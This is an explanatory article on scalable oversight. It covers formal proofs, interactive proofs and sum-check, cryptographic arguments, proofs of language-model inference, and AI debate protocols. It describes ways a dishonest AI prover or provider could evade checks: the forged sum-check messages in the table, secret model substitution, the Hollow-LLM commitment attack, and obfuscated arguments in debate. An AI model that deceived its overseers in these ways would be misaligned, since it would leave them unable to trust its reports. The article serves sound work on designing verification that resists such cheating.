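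Checking would expose this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, since it can pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the code proved the full conjecture. The Lean version of the matrix result is also slightly narrower than the paper's version. Maier notes that it leaves out division and the exact constant in the lower bound.

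For the Riemann hypothesis, Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only 19 lines to read for the statements of the five theorems that the code proves, or 24 with the list of axioms. The main theorem is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Each exception needs some thought. The function really is zero at −2, −4 and so on, so the statement would be false without the first exception. At s = 1 the function has no value, but Lean requires one, and the definition happens to produce about −0.977. Since this isn't zero, the second exception makes no difference, but if the definition had produced 0, the statement would have been false without it. It would be worse to also exclude every number whose real part isn't 1/2, because the statement would then be true wherever the function's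 zeros were.

The twenty or so lines also depend on the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts have vetted. Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. The company Axiom has released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of a certain kind of algebraic structure. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem.

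So the amount of human work depends on the length of the statement, not the length of the proof. That is encouraging for an overseer with a short, precise question, but it doesn't explain the answer to her. Mathematicians knew that Alpöge's proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof, and a draft from 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

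### Claims without short certificates

For some problems, no type of certificate lets an overseer confirm every "yes" answer in polynomial time, however capable the prover is. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem for nondeterministic machines, which can guess a certificate and then check it. Given exponential time, these machines can solve problems outside NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time.

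The theorem also applies to smaller time limits. There is a problem whose "yes" answers all have certificates that a checker can test in about n^3 steps, but no type of certificate for this problem works for a checker limited to n^2 steps.

However, these are problems for machines that can guess, which real AI systems can't do. An overseer would rather know whether an ordinary program's answers have short certificates. For programs that run in exponential time, this is the question of whether NP equals EXP. The hierarchy theorems don't settle this, because each one compares machines of a single kind. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ.

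Suppose a system reports that White can force a win from some position on an n-by-n chessboard. The obvious certificate is a complete strategy, with a reply to everything Black might do. If Black has 30 possible moves each turn, a strategy that lasts for ten of Black's turns must cover 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, sequences. There may be a much shorter way to certify a win, but deciding whether White can win from such positions is as hard as any problem in EXP, so short certificates exist for all the winning positions only if NP equals EXP.

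The corresponding question for polynomial time is closer to the dispatcher's situation. If an ordinary program takes n^3 steps to reach a "yes", is there always a certificate she could check in n^2 steps? The hierarchy theorems don't settle that either. They also assume she can only read what the prover gives her, and she may be able to check more if she can ask the prover questions.

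## Checking a long computation with the help of an untrusted prover

The certificate for a win at chess was too long to read because it had to include a reply to every move Black might make. An overseer who can question the prover needs to read only the answers to the questions she asks. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate to a proof in a book, which a reader can check but can't ask questions about.

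Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s, in which a polynomial-time verifier questions a prover that may have unlimited compute. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, while a dishonest prover, whatever its strategy, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. This probability is called the soundness error. The verifier has to choose its questions at random, because if the prover could predict them, it could write its answers beforehand and the exchange would be no more powerful than a certificate.

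Random spot checks aren't enough. If a system adds up a billion numbers and falsifies one of them, an overseer who checks a thousand at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, avoids this problem by treating the numbers as values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false value at one point can be detected at almost any other.

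### The sum-check protocol on a small example

Suppose a depot has two vans, A and B, and a mechanic. At least one van must go out, and if van A goes, the mechanic must go too. Let x, y and z stand for van A, van B and the mechanic, each equal to 1 if it goes out and 0 if it stays. A system claims that exactly four of the eight possible plans obey both rules.

The overseer first turns the rules into arithmetic. The expression x + y − xy is 1 if at least one van goes and 0 if neither does. The expression 1 − x + xz is 0 if van A goes without the mechanic and 1 otherwise. Their product is

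g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz),

which is 1 for every permitted plan and 0 for every other plan. The claim is therefore that the eight values of g add up to 4.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The polynomial g has a value for any x, y and z from 0 to 100, even though x = 5 doesn't describe a plan. The protocol then runs as follows:

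1. The prover adds up g over the four choices of y and z and sends the result as a polynomial in x, which is 2 + x − x². The overseer checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 2, add up to 4. She picks a random number, say 5, and works out the polynomial's value there, which is −18, or 83 modulo 101.
2. The prover fixes x at 5, adds up g over the two choices of z and sends 86 + 12y. The values at 0 and 1 are 86 and 98, which add up to 184, or 83. The overseer picks 20 and gets the value 23.
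3. The prover fixes y at 20 and sends 98 + 29z. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 225, or 23. The overseer picks 7 and gets 99.
4. The overseer works out g(5, 20, 7) herself. It is also 99, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that five plans are permitted. The honest first message would fail the test, because its values add up to 4, so the prover must send a different polynomial. The table shows one way to cheat when the random numbers are the same.

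| Round | Total the message must match | False message | Random number | Value of false message | Honest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 + 2x − x² | 5 | 88 | 83 |
| 2 | 88 | 86 + 17y | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 3 | 22 | 98 + 28z | 7 | 92 | 99 |

Every message passes the test for its round, but each one leaves the prover with another false value to defend. At the end, the overseer finds that g(5, 20, 7) is 99, not 92, so she rejects.

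A cheating prover goes undetected only if, in some round, a false message and the honest one agree at the overseer's random number. The overseer rejects any message of degree above 2 in round 1, or above 1 in rounds 2 and 3. In round 1 the two messages therefore differ by a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, which is zero for at most 2 of the 101 numbers. In rounds 2 and 3 the difference has degree at most 1, so the messages agree for at most one number in each round. The probability that the prover goes undetected is at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101, or about 4%, whatever it sends.

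A larger prime makes an error much less likely. With 100 yes-or-no choices there are 2^100 plans, about 10^30, but the overseer receives only 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once. She needs a prime above 2^100, so that a false count can't equal the true one modulo the prime. If each choice appears in at most ten rules, the degrees add up to at most 1,000, so a cheating prover escapes detection with probability below 10^−27. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked version of the argument in Isabelle, a language for formal proofs.

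### IP = PSPACE

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, meaning that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class that limits memory but not time. The proof expresses a PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating choices, such as the claim that there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is a move for White, and so on. "For every" becomes a product, "there is" becomes a close relative of a sum, and a version of the sum-check protocol removes one choice at a time. An extra step stops the products from driving up the degrees of the polynomials.

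This covers the claim that no round trip is shorter than the dispatcher's 176 kilometres, even though no short certificate for that claim is known. The claim means that the number of shorter round trips is zero, and a prover can prove a count. Chess on an n-by-n board may still be out of reach, because it has an interactive proof with a single prover only if PSPACE equals EXP.

The theorem assumes the prover has unlimited compute, which no real system has. In the example with 100 choices, a prover that followed the protocol in the obvious way would have to add about 10^30 values.

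### Delegating a computation

In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol in which the prover does little more work than the computation itself requires. It applies to circuits arranged in layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below.

The prover starts by stating the output. The overseer can write a gate's value as a sum over all pairs of gates in the layer below, where pairs that don't feed the gate contribute zero. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about this sum to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that passes through all the values in the layer below. The prover and the overseer repeat this one layer at a time until the claim is about the input, which the overseer has, so she can check the claim herself.

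Suppose a circuit has 1,000 layers of a billion gates each. Labeling a billion gates takes 30 bits, and the sum runs over pairs of gates, so each layer takes about 60 rounds. The overseer makes about 60,000 small checks and reads the input once, while the prover evaluates 10^12 gates. In general, her time is close to the sum of the input length and the circuit's depth (its number of layers), multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) reports that the 2008 prover may take longer than the computation by a logarithmic factor, and that Justin Thaler's 2013 version may reduce this to a constant factor.

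The circuit's wiring has to follow a simple rule, because otherwise the overseer would spend as long reading the wiring diagram as doing the computation. The circuit also has to be shallow, because if every step of the route planner depends on the one before, the depth is about T and checking saves her no time.

In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum removed the limit on depth for programs that run in polynomial time and use much less memory than the length of their input. Their protocol needs only a fixed number of rounds.

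### Arguments that rely on cryptography

An overseer can check almost any long computation quickly if she assumes that the prover can't break certain cryptography. Theorists call a protocol that relies on such an assumption an argument. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, defines arguments as sound only against provers with bounded compute. A false claim may have a proof that would convince the overseer, but finding it would take more compute than the prover is assumed to have.

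Joe Kilian built the first short arguments in 1992 from the PCP theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe this theorem as a way to encode the solution to a problem so that a verifier learns something useful about whether it is correct by reading just three random bits. The argument has four steps:

1. The prover records all T steps of the computation in an encoding that spreads any error over a large share of the record.
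2. It applies a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, to each piece of the record, then to pairs of those strings, and so on until one string is left. It sends that string to the overseer.
3. The overseer picks a few random positions in the record.
4. The prover reveals what the record has there, with the roughly log T strings that connect each position to the string it sent. The overseer checks that everything fits.

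Her running time is the time to read the input plus a term polylogarithmic in T, meaning one that grows like a power of log T. For the planner's six hours, log T is about 44, and 44³ is only about 85,000, although real systems have large constant factors.

The overseer has to assume that nobody can find two texts with the same hash, because a prover who could do that could change the record after seeing her questions. Most practical systems also remove the interaction, using the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover derives the random questions by hashing its own messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later. The usual security analysis treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. The prover can also keep changing its messages until it gets questions that a false proof can pass, so the soundness error has to be tiny. Short non-interactive arguments are called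 SNARKs, and some of them need a trusted party to generate the parameters.

### Why the time hierarchy theorem still holds

The time hierarchy theorem limits what an overseer can find out on her own in t steps. In these protocols, the prover carries out all T steps. The overseer accepts a small chance of error and, in an argument, an unproved assumption about what the prover can compute.

The system defeated a lone overseer by running a copy of her program, but it can't do that here because her verdict depends on the prover's answers. To predict her verdict, the system would have to produce those answers too, and an honest prover has to follow the system's whole run before it can answer. The system would run out of time, as it did against an overseer who re-ran it.

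If the prover and the overseer together needed far fewer than T steps for every problem that takes T steps, one machine could play both parts and solve all those problems in far fewer than T steps. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out for a deterministic machine, but this machine would toss coins. Nobody has proved that coin-tossing machines can't be that much faster, though few theorists expect them to be.

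The overseer also depends on the prover's cooperation. If the prover refuses to answer, she can't tell whether the claim was false or it was unwilling to do the work.

### What it costs to prove a language model's output

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company can't tell which model wrote the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The paper proposes proofs of inference, which prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, and suggests they could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

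Such proofs used to require too much computation to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead of a SNARK at a factor of 1,000 or more, because the prover does heavy cryptographic work for every elementary step. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it.

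*DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments for a 2,000-token reply. That estimate looks much too high. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that zkLLM commits to a model only once, and takes its 803-second proving time to cover 2,048 tokens.

Solberg's own system, also called Sable, produces proofs for models of about 30 billion parameters on a single graphics processor (GPU). The checking times below are for one core of an ordinary processor.

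| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 40.2 s | 345.7 MiB |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 26.5 s | 165.1 MiB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 20.2 s | 106.2 MiB |

With four times as many tokens, the proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 4.3 times as long to produce but only about twice as long to check.

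An overseer with the weights and a similar GPU would do better to re-run the model, since Solberg's software does the work in the first row in 1.86 seconds. The proof is for people who have neither. That work takes about 2.7 × 10^14 operations, assuming roughly two per parameter per token, or three days at a billion operations a second. Solberg expects a better-optimised checker to need only a few seconds.

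Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running Qwen2.5-32B in the same software, and about 90 times as long as running it in a faster standard engine. At public GPU prices, a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

Sable also lowers the model's quality. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. A proof requires every rounding to be exactly defined, so Sable runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard test text, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original.

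Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve takes 223 seconds on one GPU to prove a batch of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each, and each proof is about 18.8 MB. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after the text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the system's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Unlike Sable, FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model.

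These speeds depend on specialised software and fast GPUs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, using a different system and 32 processor threads.

### Proving only a random part

A prover can save most of the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the prover commits to the value of every artificial neuron, and the overseer then checks one random path from the output back to the input. She checks a whole path because the traces of two different models often differ only in the late layers, and checks at random places would tend to miss the difference. Sampling cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But the security argument covers only a prover who substitutes a model that behaves very differently. The evidence that the method resists other kinds of cheating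 is that several natural attacks failed in experiments.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples blocks of the computation, weighted by how much compute they take, which lets the provider keep its normal floating-point software. If at least half of the computation is bad, each sample misses the bad part with probability at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 2^−105. This many samples are needed because a provider can generate its own questions and try repeatedly. Even after 2^64 attempts, its chance of success is about 2^−41.

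However, a provider that skips just under half of the computation may pass every time. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work about 6.6-fold. Even with sampling, large models take a long time to prove. According to Song, proving 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model took 1,259 seconds in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

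### What a proof of inference establishes

A proof of inference establishes that a certain program, with certain weights, produces a given output from a given prompt. It doesn't establish that the output is correct or honest, so the proof is just as valid if the model gives a wrong medical dose or writes a dishonest report.

Song claims only that the provider holds a record of a computation that follows the published rules. The provider may have produced that record after sending the reply. The scheme also does not protect against the model cutting its reasoning short or a tool giving it false information.

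The proof identifies the model by a hash that the provider publishes in advance. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the hash. If they are secret, the customer needs some other reason to believe that the hash belongs to the tested model. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a model with a large architecture but trivial weights, such as zeros. The proofs are valid even though the model does very little real computation.

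For Sable, the program is the whole-number version of the model, so safety tests on the original don't automatically apply to it. Unless someone checks the properties of this version, the customer knows only which program produced the reply.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove that its answer is right. The model first gives an answer y to a question x. A verifier then sends it a series of queries and accepts or rejects y. The verifier is an ordinary, untrained program that people write for one kind of task and prove to be sound.

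The paper combines a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every model, including one with unlimited compute and access to the verifier's code. The model's ability to prove its answers is guaranteed only on average. A model is β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. If the soundness error is s, such a model must be correct with probability at least β − s.

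A model that gets 90% of algebra questions right on a benchmark might still be wrong about a particular user's question. If the verifier accepts the answer to that question, the user can rely on it, except for the small soundness error. A rejection is less informative, since the model may have found the right answer but failed to prove it.

The paper gives two ways to train such a model:

- In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate conversations in which the verifier accepted. This requires an honest prover, or some other source of such conversations. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper also proves how many examples are enough.
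- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The model must already succeed some of the time, so transcript learning can provide the starting point.

Amit and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Suppose the model answers 6 for 84 and 30. A verifier can confirm that 6 divides both numbers, and the model can supply the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Papernotes' summary of the paper, reports that the model answered correctly and proved it 96% of the time when trained with an annotated form of transcript learning.

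That task is simple and has a short certificate. In principle the method extends to any task with an interactive proof, including every decision problem in PSPACE, but someone has to write a sound verifier for each task, and the model has to be able to learn to act as the prover.

### Why the task has to be a formal computation

All these methods need an exact description of what they are checking. When the overseer checks that a model was run correctly, that description is the model's own program, which exists even if nobody can define a good reply. Checking that the answer itself is correct requires somebody to define "correct" precisely enough for a program to apply the definition.

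The depot example shows why. The overseer wrote the two rules as formulas, and the protocol tested the formulas at x = 5, y = 20 and z = 7, which don't describe any plan. The protocol relies mostly on such points to catch lies, because a lie about a single plan changes the values at almost all of them. Suppose a third rule requires the plan to seem reasonable to an experienced driver. The driver can judge each of the eight real plans but has no opinion about values such as x = 5, y = 20 and z = 7.

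Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box that a computation can consult. They point out that neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem holds for computations with such access, and they restore efficient checking by making two provers compete.

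## Two competing AI systems before a judge with little time

An experienced driver can't answer the sum-check protocol's questions about points such as x = 5, which don't describe any real plan. Making up answers wouldn't help, because the protocol works only if all her answers fit a single low-degree polynomial.

Complexity theorists model a person like her as an oracle. By 1994 they had shown that IP = PSPACE can fail when the prover and verifier share an oracle, which means the result does not relativise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of UK AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

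There is another obstacle besides algebra. Suppose a computation asks drivers 1,000 separate questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is even. One false answer reverses the result, and random spot checks would probably miss it. Chen and colleagues explain that this is roughly why no efficient method with a single prover works for every computation that consults an oracle, a result Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025.

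A second AI system that gains from exposing the first one can solve this problem. If it predicts the drivers' answers well, it can point out the false one, and the overseer then has to ask only one driver one question.

### A game that ends in one question

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements, with a person judging which was more truthful and useful. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE. According to the abstract, a judge who examines answers directly can answer only problems in NP.

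Like Shamir's proof of IP = PSPACE, theirs starts by writing the problem as a formula with alternating choices, such as

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z),

which means that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes φ true. For example, let x be a van's departure time, y the traffic and z the road it takes, and let φ be true if an experienced driver would call the resulting day reasonable. The formula then claims that for some departure time, whatever the traffic, one of the roads gives a reasonable day. Suppose the driver would judge the eight possible days as follows.

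| Departure | Traffic | Ring road | Coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Clear | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
| Early | Jammed | Unreasonable | Reasonable |
| Late | Clear | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Late | Jammed | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |

The proponent, which defends the claim, chooses x and z, and the opponent chooses y. The proponent chooses an early departure, the opponent chooses jammed traffic, and the proponent then chooses the coast road. The judge asks the driver about that one day, and she calls it reasonable, so the proponent wins. The opponent would also have lost by choosing clear traffic, because the proponent would then have chosen the ring road.

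If the driver disliked the coast road on that day too, the claim would be false, and the opponent could always win by choosing jammed traffic. In general, the side that is right has a winning strategy. With 100 alternating two-way choices there are 2^100 possible outcomes, but the judge hears only 100 moves and considers the one outcome they lead to.

The rules of the game don't depend on how the driver forms her opinions, so the result holds relative to any oracle. Debate also can't solve any problem outside PSPACE, because a program can find the winner by trying the moves one line of play at a time, which takes only polynomial memory.

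### What other proposals could reach

Cross-examination makes debate more powerful. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work on cross-examination by a team at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The opponent can question separate copies of the proponent, none of which knows what the others have answered, so the proponent can't adjust its story as it goes along. If the proponent claims to have a certificate far too long for anyone to read, the opponent can ask different copies about different parts and show the judge a few parts that conflict.

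Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, compared debate with other proposals for supervising AI by the largest class of problems each could provably handle. The table follows the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

| Class | Problems in the class | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making, recursive reward modelling, approval-based amplification, imitative amplification |
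| NEXP | "Yes" answers have certificates checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by some program, however slow | Market making or imitative amplification, with pointers |

In amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the model, and the model learns to imitate her answers or produce answers she approves of. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help her evaluate the next model. In market making, one model predicts her final conclusion, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Pointers let her refer to objects that are too long to read.

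The proof for EXP shows how a person can supervise a computation that is far too long for her to run herself. Suppose a program runs for 2^100 steps. A step number fits in about 100 bits, so she can ask the model what the program was doing at any step i. She can also work out what the answer should be from the model's answers about step i − 1. If the model's answers always match hers, they are right about the start, therefore about step 1, and so on to the end.

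The list gives only lower bounds, so a proposal may rank low only because nobody has found a better proof. The bounds also assume that the human can solve any problem in P, given access to the model, and that training produces a perfect model. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time program solves every problem in EXP. A model that runs in polynomial time can't reach the optimum that the proofs for EXP assume, so a safety argument based on that optimum doesn't automatically apply to it.

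### Pointing to one wrong step

Cross-examination also lets a judge check a long ordinary computation by looking at a single step. Suppose we add a third rule to the two depot rules, that an experienced driver must find the plan reasonable. The plan is to send out van A with the mechanic and keep van B in. The proponent claims that this plan obeys all three rules, but the driver would object to it. The proponent has to write out every step, and the table shows two ways it could lie.

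| Step | True answer | Lie at step 3 | Lie at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least one van goes out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Van A doesn't go without the mechanic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The driver finds the plan reasonable | No | **Yes** | No |
| 4. Steps 1 and 2 are both "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Steps 3 and 4 are both "yes" | No | Yes | **Yes** |

If the proponent lies at step 3, the opponent points there and the judge asks the driver. If it lies at step 5, the judge can see that the answer doesn't follow from steps 3 and 4. Whenever the final answer is false, the list has a first false answer. That answer depends only on true ones, so the judge can tell that it is wrong by checking that step alone.

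*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reading log s + 3 bits is enough for the judge when the circuit has s gates. Of these, log s bits identify the gate the opponent has pointed to, one gives that gate's claimed output, and two give its inputs. For 10^15 gates, the total is about 53 bits.

The judge can't do much better in general. If she reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, her verdict depends on fewer than 2^k positions in the input. She must therefore read at least log n bits to answer a question that depends on all n bits of the input. Tossing coins reduces this number by at most about three bits if she accepts an error probability of one third.

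The paper's main theorem is that the judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. After an ordinary debate, the proponent writes out the computation the judge would have done to reach her verdict, and the opponent points to an error in it.

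According to the paper's conclusion, the judge reads around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is the minimum, and the actual number depends on the size of the judge's computation. It is about 63 bits if the computation takes n^3 gates.

The proponent, however, has to write down the value of every gate, which takes 125 terabytes for a circuit with 10^15 gates. Another protocol in the paper shortens the transcript but gives the judge more to read. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which input to follow down to the layer below, until they reach a bit of the original input. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of a billion gates, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits instead of 43, but the debaters write only about 1,000 bits instead of 10^12.

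These theorems assume all-powerful debaters and optimal play by the honest side. An opponent needs only enough compute to evaluate a circuit to find a wrong gate in it, but may need exponential time for a problem in PSPACE. The bits in these results also aren't human judgements. The paper leaves open how many questions about human values a debate would need, and whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

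### Debaters with limited compute

Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater, while the dishonest debater may have unlimited compute. The table gives the paper's bounds for a computation that takes T steps, uses S cells of memory, and relies on people's answers to questions of length l.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions the judge asks people |
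|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, no cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Fixed answers, cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Varying answers, cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

Without cross-examination, the proponent states what the computation looked like halfway through, and the opponent chooses the half it disputes. They repeat this until a single step is left. The route planner's six-hour computation, about 2 × 10^13 steps, would take about 45 rounds.

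The last row is for questions on which people disagree. The debaters treat each answer as a probability, such as a 75% chance that a randomly chosen person would say "yes". Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final output changes by less than K times that amount. Averaging many people's answers meets this condition with a small K, but checking whether an even number of them said "yes" does not. Every computation meets it for some K of about T, but the method saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than √T. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise this probability.

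The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proponent leaves out a study and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and the proponent wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it can be huge. The protocol as written takes 192d²·log 100 judgements to settle a disputed step, where d is 150 times K, rounded up. Even if K is 1, that is about 20 million judgements. A tighter analysis might reduce this figure a lot, but for now it is too large to be practical.

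People answer questions only during training. The debaters use their own predictions of what people would say, and once the models are in use, users accept the proponent's answer unless the opponent objects. The method also works when the proponent has to find the solution itself. The proponent then writes out the solution and an argument that it is correct, and the debaters argue over whether that argument passes a careful human check.

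The main limitation is that the proponent has to produce the whole argument in a form that people could check given enough time. Because the honest debater has only polynomial time, the method works only for arguments of polynomial length.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate avoids writing out the whole argument. The proponent splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. But the opponent has to know which of the smaller claims is false.

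Suppose the proponent claims that 8,051 is prime. Any composite number has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. The proponent therefore splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into eight ranges of 11 and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor of 8,051. The claim about the last range is false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. The opponent can find 83 by trial and error and dispute that claim.

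Now suppose the number is the product of two random primes of 300 digits each. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without finding a divisor, but nobody has published a practical way to find one. The opponent can show that one of the eight claims is false, but neither system can identify which. If the opponent guesses at every round, its chance of reaching the divisor is about one in 10^300.

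This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't take an opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same of a correct argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so they expect that training could lead debaters to use them in some settings.

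### An opponent that gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round works as follows:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible answers.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate moves to that claim. The prover has to bet on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

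After d rounds, a person judges the final claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover bet in the right direction, and loses if it bet in the wrong one. The prover can also win bets in earlier rounds if the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims are inconsistent with its estimate for the claim they came from.

In the 600-digit example, the estimator can give each of the eight claims a 1/8 chance of being false. The prover doesn't know which one is false, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/8. After another round, the error is about 1/64. So the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

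The same defence can defeat honest provers. If a conclusion depends on every one of 100 claims, an estimator can cast doubt on it by giving each claim a 1% chance of being wrong. The paper therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each smaller claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, even if the errors are related. If the conclusion needs all q claims, ρ = q, but if it needs only a majority and two thirds are true, ρ = 4 however many claims there are.

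The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on all but a share γ of questions, the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly, and that the argument is ρ-stable on all but a share γ. Then, on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator is a circuit with O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) gates, each of which may run a model as powerful as the prover.

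The paper describes the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but the bound allows much more. The factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims, is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so q must stay small. The error η must also be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or the payoffs won't distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this alone makes 1/η² more than 16 million.

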